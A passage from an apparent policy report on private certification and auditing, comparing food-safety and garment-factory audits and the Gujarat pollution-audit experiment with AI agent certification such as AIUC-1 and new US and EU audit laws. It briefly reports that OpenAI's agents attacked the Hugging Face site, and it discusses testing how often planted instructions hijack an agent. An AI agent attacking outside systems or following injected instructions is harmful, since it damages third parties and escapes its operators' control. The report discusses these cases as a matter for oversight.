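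In practice, buyers face liability for an outbreak only when the illnesses can be traced to their source. Without tracing, 147 illnesses in 28 states would have looked like isolated cases, and neither Kroger nor Primus would have faced a claim. Tracing also allows buyers and auditors to correct flaws in certification. After the outbreak, retailers began testing cantaloupes for bacteria, and Primus told the committee that buyers would now require auditors to swab surfaces in the plants.

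The Food Safety Modernization Act, which President Obama had signed that January, addressed several weaknesses these cases exposed. It required the FDA to write binding rules for growing and packing produce, so auditors could no longer dismiss all of its advice as opinion. It also required better tracing records for high-risk foods, though the FDA did not finish that rule until 2022. For imported food, it created a system in which the FDA recognizes accreditation bodies, which approve auditors. These auditors must make unannounced visits and notify the FDA at once if they find a serious risk to public health. The food industry had strongly resisted an earlier proposal to have auditors alert the authorities. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister 2014) lists the import system among eight federal programs that rely on approved private verifiers.

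This accreditation system does not cover domestic auditors, so it would not have applied to the audits of PCA or Jensen. But American food buyers still have a system of disease reporting, tracing and inspection that buyers of AI mostly lack, as a comparison with the home-care company's screening agent shows.

| What makes a failure visible and costly | Contaminated melon | Wrongly rejected job applicant |
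|---|---|---|
| The victim notices | Falls ill and sees a doctor | Receives an ordinary rejection |
| Someone collects the cases | Health departments and the CDC | Nobody, unless applicants complain or sue |
| Evidence links the harm to one supplier | Bacterial strains and shipping records | The agent's logs, which the applicant can't see |
| An official can test the product | FDA inspectors take samples | Regulators can investigate, but seldom test the agent |
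| Binding rules give auditors a minimum | Food law, with firmer rules for produce since the 2011 Act | Discrimination law, but few rules on how to test an agent |

Some AI harms are closer to food poisoning. The customer misled by Air Canada's chatbot, for example, knew whose chatbot it was. In cases like his, buyers have good reason to demand strict tests, and certification could work at least as well as it has for food.

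The logs that AIUC-1 requires could help trace the applicant's rejection to the agent, much as shipping records help trace contaminated food to a plant. But health officials start with sick people and work back to the plant, whereas the employer and vendor, who hold the logs, have no list of the people the agent wrongly rejected.

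## Labor standards: what audit records and an audit experiment showed

Protecting garment workers through buyer-driven certification is harder than protecting people who eat melons, because the workers aren't the retailer's customers. A shirt looks the same whether or not the factory that made it had working fire exits. Western brands began writing codes of conduct for their suppliers in the 1990s, after campaigns against sweatshops, and have sent private auditors into the factories ever since. Researchers can now study many years of those audits, as well as two disasters at factories that auditors had visited.

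### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On September 11, 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a Karachi factory that worked mostly for the German discount chain KiK. Three weeks earlier the factory had obtained a certificate under SA8000, a standard that covers safety, pay, working hours, child labor and union rights.

Four organizations had a role in that certificate, according to *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* by Clean Clothes Campaign, an advocacy group that took the victims' side. Social Accountability International (SAI), a nonprofit, wrote the standard. A related body, SAAS, accredited the certifiers. The Italian certifier RINA issued the certificate but subcontracted the inspection to RI&CA, a company that SAAS had not accredited and that approved an unusually high share of factories in Pakistan. The campaign writes that RINA never visited the factory.

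A federal report on the fire said the factory had no fire alarms. Two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, grids covered the windows, and an illegally built wooden mezzanine burned and blocked the stairs. Police investigators estimated that 1,293 workers were in the building, but the factory had registered only 268 with the social security office. An auditor with no knowledge of fire safety could have noticed this discrepancy from the paperwork.

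RINA maintains that the factory complied with the standard when audited, and that photographs taken after the fire show substantially different conditions. Aleem Ahmed, who worked there for five years, told Clean Clothes Campaign that managers installed fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. Both accounts could be true if managers prepared the factory only for audits, as a former manager said happened at Peanut Corporation of America. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of setting the fire after the owners refused to pay extortion money, but the locked exits help explain why so many people died.

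After the fire, SAI and SAAS called RINA "solely responsible" for decisions at the factory, and RINA blamed the government for not following up its inspections. In its *Q & A* (2012), SAI wrote that it was horrified by the fire and that SAAS had learned of the certificate from RINA. SAAS then stopped certifiers from subcontracting audits in Pakistan.

In 2018, survivors, unions and campaign groups took RINA to the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. They argued that RINA should have found child labor, forced overtime and deficient fire systems, according to OECD Watch. The office published its final statement in December 2020, according to the OECD's record of the case. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that RINA had refused to sign a mediated agreement that would have paid the families and required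 it to improve its audits. The office recommended a "humanitarian gesture", according to Clean Clothes Campaign. RINA promised scholarships for Pakistani schoolchildren but rejected any liability.

KiK paid $1 million in emergency relief, less than 0.05% of its annual sales by the campaigners' estimate, and in 2016 agreed to pay about $5 million more. Four victims sued KiK in Germany, but the court dismissed the case in 2019 because they had filed too late.

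Seven months after the Karachi fire, an eight-story building near Dhaka called Rana Plaza collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them workers in its five garment factories. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered people back to work. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories under the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an association of mostly European retailers. The association said afterward that its audits did not cover structural safety.

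In Karachi, the standard required a safe workplace, but the auditors passed a factory that lacked one. A more careful or more independent auditor might have saved lives. At Rana Plaza, the code didn't cover the hazard that killed people, so even a completely honest auditor could have given the factories a good score. The screening agent that marks down applicants with gaps in employment is closer to the Rana Plaza case, because AIUC-1 doesn't require anyone to compare rejection rates.

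### What thousands of audits recorded

Two disasters are weak evidence about the average factory. Campaigners had singled out Nike in the 1990s, which gave it more reason than most brands to make audits work, and it let researchers study its records. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause (2007) analyzed audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Conditions at almost 80% of the suppliers stayed the same or got worse.

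Monitoring worked better where Nike also helped suppliers schedule their work and improve quality. Locke and Monica Romis compared two Mexican plants that made clothes for Nike and had similar audit scores, but workers in one plant earned more and had more say over how they did their jobs. An audit that checks only whether a plant meets the minimum gives both the same mark. Locke's later research traced some of the excessive overtime in supply chains to brands changing orders late without moving the delivery date.

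Something similar can happen with AI. An employer that gives its recruiters ten seconds to review each rejection will make the screening agent's mistakes worse, just as UnitedHealthcare's alleged target for patients' stays would have made a prediction error harder to correct. Certification of the vendor's product does not show what deadlines the customer sets.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 audits by one auditing company to see which features of the auditors predicted how many violations they reported. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

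The result on all-male teams may arise because most garment workers are women, and a woman may be slower to describe harassment to a man she has just met. If so, the makeup of a team that tests AI also matters. Testers who have never taken years off to raise children may not think to test a hiring system with a CV that has a gap in it.

Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University, in *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021), examined tens of thousands of audits and found that nearly half rested on falsified or unreliable information. A typical method is to keep a second set of time sheets for auditors. He concluded that about two decades of private auditing had brought no sustained improvement in working conditions. The flat averages may hide some improvement, because if auditors became better at spotting false time sheets, they would have recorded more violations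 even while factories were getting better. But a brand that relied on the reports couldn't have told whether conditions were improving either.

AIUC-1 is stronger than most factory audits on this point, because AIUC's testers run the agent themselves instead of relying only on the vendor's description. Audits under ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 depend more on records. Even with AIUC-1, a vendor could in principle submit a carefully configured version for testing and sell customers a different one. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions, tools and data flows the auditor covered.

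### Fire extinguishers and unions

In *Do Workers Benefit from Ethical Trade?* (2007), Stephanie Barrientos and Sally Smith drew on a study of suppliers in five countries for the Ethical Trading Initiative, a British alliance of companies, unions and charities. They found that private codes had improved "outcome standards", such as safety equipment, working hours and minimum wages, at many sites but had done little for "process rights", such as freedom to join a union and protection from discrimination. Casual and migrant workers gained least.

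Part of the reason is that some violations are easier for auditors to detect than others. An auditor can count fire extinguishers in an afternoon, but a worker who expects to lose her job for joining a union is unlikely to say so to an auditor whom her manager has just shown in. Brands also have less incentive to protect the right to organize, because workers who organize may bargain for higher pay, which raises the price of the clothes.

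The earlier arithmetic implied that certified factories would improve mainly on abuses that shoppers hear about. The evidence fits that prediction only roughly. Shoppers seldom hear whether a plant in Vietnam records overtime correctly, yet codes improved some conditions of that kind. Besides publicity, what it costs an auditor to check a condition and a factory to fix it also seems to matter.

In AI, the closest match to the extinguishers is the set of safeguards that AIUC-1 requires, such as content filters, activity logs, access limits and plans for a data breach. The closest match to the rights would be the notice, reasons and human review that AIUC-1 doesn't guarantee a rejected applicant, and the freedom to join with other applicants to question the system. Rights are valuable partly because the people who hold them can find problems that auditors never thought to list. Workers in Karachi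 knew the doors were locked, but they had no safe way to say so and nobody was obliged to act on it.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, brands and two global union federations signed a different kind of private agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which was legally binding for five years. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and it covered over 1,600 factories. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran it.

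Engineers inspected the factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and the Accord published the results. Signatory brands had to make sure suppliers could afford the repairs, for example through loans or continued orders, and had to stop buying from factories that refused to make the repairs. Workers could refuse unsafe work and complain to the Accord directly. If a brand didn't keep its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration. They did so twice, and one of the brands agreed in a settlement to pay $2.3 million, mostly toward repairs.

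By the time the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections, according to the Accord's figures. In an independent study, Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath (2023) used national surveys from before and after the collapse to compare garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries. Working conditions in garments improved by 0.8 standard deviations relative to the others, a large change. This estimate includes the effects of everything that followed the disaster, such as a higher minimum wage and a rival safety program run by North American retailers, so the Accord's share of the improvement is unknown.

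Laura Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, tested one part of that rival program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, with an experiment in 84 factories. The Alliance began enforcing a Bangladeshi law that requires joint safety committees of workers and managers earlier in a randomly chosen group of factories than in the rest. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, with no apparent harm to wages or productivity. These modest gains can be attributed to the enforcement because the factories were chosen at random.

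A brand that is alone in requiring new fire doors pays more for its shirts than its competitors do. The Accord solved this problem by having some 200 brands make the same promises. Any of them could be taken to arbitration, and a supplier couldn't easily avoid the requirements by switching customers. But the Accord's scope was fixed. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord had inspected, and killed 13 people. The inspection program hadn't covered boilers, and the Accord began to work on them only afterward.

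An AI version of the Accord might be a contract between large employers and unions. The employers would agree to buy only hiring software that outsiders have tested for unequal rejection rates, publish the results, and submit to arbitration. Nothing prevents such a contract today. But the Accord came about within weeks because television showed a building collapse that had killed more than a thousand people, with brand labels in the rubble. Wrongful rejections are not visible in this way, and most applicants belong to no union that could sign for them.

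### The Gujarat experiment

Audit records don't settle whether auditors are more lenient when the supplier pays them, because factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others. An experiment can answer that question. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes one that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

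Since 1996, a court order had required Gujarat's dirtier plants to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor had to visit three times, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their approval every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Those who filed false reports could lose their approval.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

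The experiment covered 473 plants in two regions, most of them textile factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees, so that a bad report couldn't cost the auditor money.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
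- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued as before. Toward the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of those plants too, without telling the auditors in advance. The table compares the two groups. The legal limit for dust in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and a dishonest auditor who wanted to avoid attention would report a figure a little below it.

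| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in auditors' reports, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

At the plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported 7% of dust readings over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them, as the 39% in the table shows.

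Some auditing firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The bias therefore came more from the hiring arrangement than from a few dishonest firms that a better licensing exam would have kept out.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the project, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and mainly from their wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

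This happened because the regulator reserved severe penalties mostly for large violations, so honest reports threatened mainly the plants furthest over the limit. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

The results have limits, some of which Duflo and colleagues point out. They tested all four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but it began for every assigned auditor at once, so there was no comparison group for it alone. A few extremely dirty plants also enlarge the estimated fall in pollution, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped. Over more than two years,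 engineers and auditors might learn to collude. The researchers tentatively estimate that the system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but both figures depend on strong assumptions.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors choose who audits which plant. Plants still pay, but at a fixed price. The state's guidelines also require double-checks of auditors' work, according to Harvard's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State*. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that assign environmental auditors at random and bar them from auditing companies in which they have a financial interest. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits that a company commissions itself, so it isn't clear how widely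 random assignment will apply.

### What the experiment means for AI auditors

An AI vendor that picks and pays its auditor is in the position of the Gujarat plants before the reform. The same four changes would be feasible for AI agents, and having a second team repeat the tests would be cheaper because the team wouldn't have to travel to a plant. The second team would need many tries, since agents don't give identical answers each time. Suppose a tester reports that planted instructions hijack an agent in 1% of attempts, but the true rate is 5%. In 200 attempts, the second team should see about ten hijackings, give or take three, which is clearly more than the two expected at the reported rate.

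Random assignment might suit AI less well. Duflo and colleagues note that an auditor who needs a long time to learn a client's business may do better with assignments of more than a year. An auditor would need a long time to understand how an agent connects to a dozen other programs. But Short and colleagues found that repeat visitors report fewer violations, so a long assignment should still end on a fixed date.

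The experiment also shows the limits of auditor independence. It made auditors report honestly on pollutants that the law already required them to measure, to a regulator that could cut off the electricity. If the screening vendor's auditor came from a central pool, buyers would get more reliable results on leaks and hijacking. But nobody would measure the gap between applicants with and without career breaks, because the standard doesn't require it. Even if somebody did, the home-care company might file the report and change nothing.

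### A company that writes, tests, certifies and insures

AIUC's critics worry about more than the auditor's fee because the company's roles range from writing the standard to selling the insurance. Zack Korman, cited in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC gains when many vendors can meet the standard, when they pass the tests, and when they then buy its insurance.

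Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

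The founders reply that AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies, which is a real difference from the rating agencies, which didn't insure the bonds they graded. How careful this makes AIUC depends on how large and likely the claims are. Suppose a doubtful vendor would bring in $60,000 a year in fees and premiums, and certifying it adds a 3% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $30,000, so AIUC would still profit from certifying the vendor. If the added chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100,000, and AIUC would do better to refuse. AIUC has less reason to be careful if other insurers carry part of the risk.

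Combining the roles has some advantages that the critics overlook. A vendor can choose its auditor under AIUC-1 but can't choose a lenient tester, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself. That removes some of the shopping that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. After the Karachi fire, four organizations could each blame another, which AIUC will find harder to do if a certified agent causes a disaster. The arrangement still lacks somebody outside AIUC who repeats a sample of its tests and publishes how often the results agree.

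Public programs often leave the auditor's conflict of interest in place too. McAllister found that in six of the eight American federal programs she studied, companies must hire a private verifier to show compliance. Agency approval of the verifier provides some protection, but Gujarat's auditors also had official approval.

### Proposals for independence and an inquiry on donated credits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest set of proposals for auditors of the most advanced AI developers. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. People who move between AI companies and auditing firms, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new role. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less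 dependent on the companies they audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the American board that has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Two of the paper's 48 authors work at AIUC and three at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to the paper, authors other than the lead don't necessarily agree with every claim.

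Duflo and colleagues recall that three former heads of the American securities regulator testified for mandatory auditor rotation in 2002, but Congress left it out of its accounting reforms. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposed going further for AI by having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor or pay it from a central fund. It warned that nondisclosure agreements and competition for contracts also compromise auditors hired by technology companies.

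*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) argues that having a public body appoint private auditors would reduce conflicts of interest but not remove them, since an auditor might still sell the same company other services. The added bureaucracy could cause delays, and private auditors may get less access to sensitive evidence than a public body would.

METR's 2026 inquiry into OpenAI illustrates these problems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and METR investigated how the agents came to take part. METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI, as is its policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as those in the attack.

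Credits create a smaller conflict of interest than a fee because METR can't pay salaries with them, and it may be impossible to investigate a company's models without access to them. But METR relied on OpenAI for the credits it needed to investigate OpenAI, and a nonprofit would struggle to find $400,000 each time a company it wanted to examine refused to provide them. A central fund, or a legal duty to give accredited investigators free access, would provide the same credits without making investigators depend on the company's goodwill.

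The limits on what METR could examine may matter more than the credits. OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered, June 26 to July 13. Earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for fixing the problem were out of scope. Unlike RINA's subcontractor in Karachi, METR disclosed these limits, so readers can judge the findings accordingly. An assigned auditor who chose the dates could have followed the evidence beyond that period.

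Gujarat could impose assigned auditors because a court had made the audits compulsory, and even there about 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year. AIUC has no such power. If it assigned strict auditors at random, a vendor with something to hide could get a rival certificate instead, and the customer might accept either. Large buyers could prevent this by agreeing to accept only certificates from assigned auditors, much as the brands in the Accord agreed on fire doors. They have good reason to do this for leaks and hijacking, where a false certificate costs them money. For other harms, somebody with legal authority would have to assign the auditors and decide what they measure.

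## Laws that give private certificates legal effect

When a law lets judges or regulators take a private audit into account, a vendor has a reason to get one even if no customer asks. Whether outsiders benefit depends on what the auditor must check and what the vendor receives for passing. Two claims from the home-care example illustrate this. In the first, an elderly client was hurt because the screening agent credited her carer with medication training the carer never had. In the second, an applicant lost a job because the agent marked her down for a gap in employment.

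### California's verifiers and auditors

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, creates a state system for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider whether an organization can assess an AI system's risks and justify its own methods, whether it employs qualified people, and whether it manages conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

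No company has to hire an IVO, and the law doesn't say which harms an IVO must look for. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This rule applies to harm of any kind, so it covers both the client and the applicant. If the applicant sues the vendor for discrimination and the vendor produces an audit, her lawyer can ask what the auditor checked. An audit of data security should carry little weight, and one that found unequal rejection rates would help her. But she can't win just by showing that the vendor fell short of the standard, because the law creates no liability for that alone.

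Certificates that buyers already ask for could gain this status. The agency must consider existing standards and, where practicable, let companies reuse audits that meet its requirements. If the agency identified AIUC-1, an AIUC-1 audit would count as evidence in a discrimination case even though the standard doesn't require anyone to compare rejection rates.

Earlier versions of SB 813 gave vendors more legal protection. In one, certification was a defense to suits over personal injury or property damage, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The next version replaced that defense with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. By January 2026, the bill relied on a state commission and no longer included the presumption, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

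Revisions to the bill also weakened its provisions for outsiders. The June version had a seven-member commission set standards, with one seat for civil society and one for a worker representative. It also directed the commission to consider "affected populations" when deciding how much risk was acceptable, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could judge standards for every industry. The signed law has no commission and doesn't mention affected populations. Its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency decides whether to consult consumer and labor groups.

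AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They must tell the client what they couldn't examine. They must also keep their evidence for ten years, so a plaintiff's lawyer may be able to obtain it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

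The rule against auditing one's own work could affect AIUC, whose staff help vendors close gaps and then test the result. Licensed accountants meet the independence rules by following their own profession's rules. But an unregistered firm can still issue certificates that have nothing to do with state law. Registered auditors may take reasonable fees from the companies they audit, so a vendor can still choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform.

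### Ohio's presumption against liability

HB 628, which Representative T. Mathews introduced in Ohio in December 2025, would protect vendors much more. According to Maisva's (2026) *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, which describes the bill as introduced, Ohio's attorney general would license IVOs, each for particular risks. Companies could choose to have their systems verified. If a verified system then injured someone or damaged property, the court would presume the defendant not liable, provided the harm came from a risk the IVO had verified.

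The injured client would then have a much harder case. In an ordinary negligence suit, she has to show that the vendor was probably careless. To overcome Ohio's presumption, she would have to show specific misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter test. Such misconduct includes recklessness, misleading the IVO, hiding a newly found risk from it, or ignoring a correction it ordered. She would also have to prove that the misconduct caused her injury. A vendor that was careless but honest with its IVO would usually win.

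The bill would not affect the applicant's claim, because a lost job is neither a personal injury nor property damage. But the IVOs would assess systems against standards for preventing those harms, so none would have to look for the harm she suffered.

The presumption also changes what a vendor will spend on safety. Suppose the client's injury costs her $500,000, and she has a 40% chance of recovering it under ordinary law but a 10% chance against a verified vendor. For $3,000 a year, the vendor could check carers' qualifications against an official register, which would cut the yearly chance of such an injury by 2 percentage points. Under ordinary law, the check saves the vendor $4,000 a year in expected payments, more than it costs. Once the vendor is verified, the check saves only $1,000, so the vendor will run it only if the IVO requires it.

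An IVO that did require the check could protect clients better than the courts do. Many injured people never sue, and if clients recovered only 10% of the time, no vendor would run the check until an IVO required it. The presumption therefore helps outsiders if IVOs require more than vendors would do to avoid lawsuits, and hurts them if IVOs require less.

The bill puts pressure on IVOs by requiring the attorney general to revoke an IVO's license if a system it verified causes a material harm of the type the IVO is licensed to prevent. An IVO that verified 50 systems, each with a 1% chance a year of causing such a harm, would have about a 39% chance of losing its license each year, however careful it was. The attorney general may give an IVO a chance to fix the problem first, and would probably have to use that power often. The client would receive no money from a revocation.

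Three states, California, Illinois and Virginia, enacted measures on outside AI audits in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October summary by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. Ohio is not among them.

### Dean Ball's safe harbor

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI at the White House, made a similar proposal for the most advanced AI developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organizations to write standards and audit developers. Developers could choose to join one of these organizations, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless or deceitful. The government could withdraw the license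 of an organization that ignored violations.

If the home-care company told its agent to turn away older applicants, a rejected applicant could still sue the company but not the certified developer of the underlying model. That matters if the company can't pay. If the agent turned them away without being told to, the safe harbor would presumably not protect the developer, because nobody misused the model.

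The safe harbor leaves people most exposed when the only other defendant is a criminal. Sharon Brightwell, the Florida woman apparently deceived by a cloned voice, can't easily find the caller. If the voice had come from a certified developer's model, the safe harbor would protect the one company she could identify. She might lose little, because courts are often reluctant to make a toolmaker pay for a criminal's acts. A developer of the most capable models would also have to accept audits that no law now requires in most states. For harms like this one, where the victim's claim was already weak, Ball's exchange of legal protection for audits is easier to defend than a general presumption like Ohio's.

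### Defenses in Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado gave legal protection to companies that follow written frameworks. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bars companies from developing or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defense if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized risk framework. The act names one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose frameworks are voluntary. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could help a vendor show that it follows a recognized framework.

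Under the act, unequal results alone don't prove intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the rejected applicant can't sue under it, and the defense doesn't take away any claim she had. She would have to rely on ordinary employment law, as she would have before.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further, requiring reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, including hiring. A company could defend itself by showing that it followed ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework and had found and corrected the violation through testing, feedback or internal review. This protected outsiders better than Ohio's presumption did, because following a framework was no defense unless the company also fixed the problem. But here too, only the attorney general could enforce the act.

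The defense never took effect. Colorado's legislature postponed the act to June 30, 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law focuses on notices and human review. It drops the general duty of reasonable care and the defense attached to it.

### Europe's harmonised standards

The European Union's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk and requires vendors to manage risks, check their data for bias and keep records. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn these duties into technical requirements. Once the Commission cites one of the resulting "harmonised" standards in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system following the standard meets the duties it covers. Vendors of hiring software assess their own compliance, without an outside certifier.

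This design should widen what vendors check, because the law that the standard has to implement already covers the applicant's interests. But the Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, and the first one appeared only in July 2026. Lawmakers have also postponed the duties on hiring software to December 2027.

Without a standard on bias, each vendor would have to decide what adequate checking means. The home-care company's vendor might accept a system that invited applicants with employment gaps half as often as others. It could show buyers its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate wouldn't give it the legal presumption. A regulator could disagree with the vendor's threshold, but only after investigating.

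A harmonised standard would make the applicant's complaint to a regulator harder, because she would have to give the regulator a reason to look past the presumption. The standard might matter less in court. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between an Irish builder and the supplier of crushed rock that had swollen and damaged a building. It held that the presumption attached to a European standard for construction materials did not bind a national court deciding a claim under sales law. The Court of Justice has not decided the same question for the AI Act.

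### Virginia's study and the plans in Congress

Virginia's HB 797 would originally have let a state agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The technology trade group Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that it added complexity "without clear evidence of improved consumer protection". Lawmakers ordered only a study, so nobody's legal claims have changed yet. The final text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), gave a legislative commission until November 1, 2026 to report on whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. The study covers standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, so a future licensing system might leave out lost jobs.

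Illinois is the only one of the three states to make audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. But the audits check only whether developers manage catastrophic risks as the law requires. The law does not cover small screening vendors or harm to the applicants they screen.

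On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Under the draft, a federal center would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The two later introduced part of the draft, covering independent audits and transparency reports, as a House bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill is called the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

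Two provisions of the June draft could leave outsiders worse off. The draft would protect IVOs from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. After the 2011 listeria outbreak, most courts let victims sue Primus, the firm that had audited the melon farm. Depending on its terms, the federal protection could block similar suits against a careless AI verifier. The draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the sponsors want greater uniformity. If the restriction covered a state rule that protected applicants, a federal audit of frontier models would not replace that protection.

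Other federal plans differ on liability. The White House framework of March 2026 called for liability protections and for overriding some state laws, according to Proskauer's *White House AI framework stakes out national policy position*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Congress has passed none of these plans. In September, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that the process could be slow (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*).

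| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Injured client | Rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 2028 | Audit is evidence for either side | Audit is evidence for either side |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Court presumes no liability for a verified risk | Claim unchanged |
| Ball's safe harbor | Proposal | Can't sue a certified developer over a customer's misuse | Can't sue a certified developer over a customer's misuse |
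| Texas act | In force | Claim unchanged | Can't sue under the act |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Replaced before it took effect | Claim unchanged | Couldn't have sued under the act |
| EU harmonised standards | Duties for hiring software start in December 2027 | Presumption may not bind a court | Harder to persuade a regulator to act |
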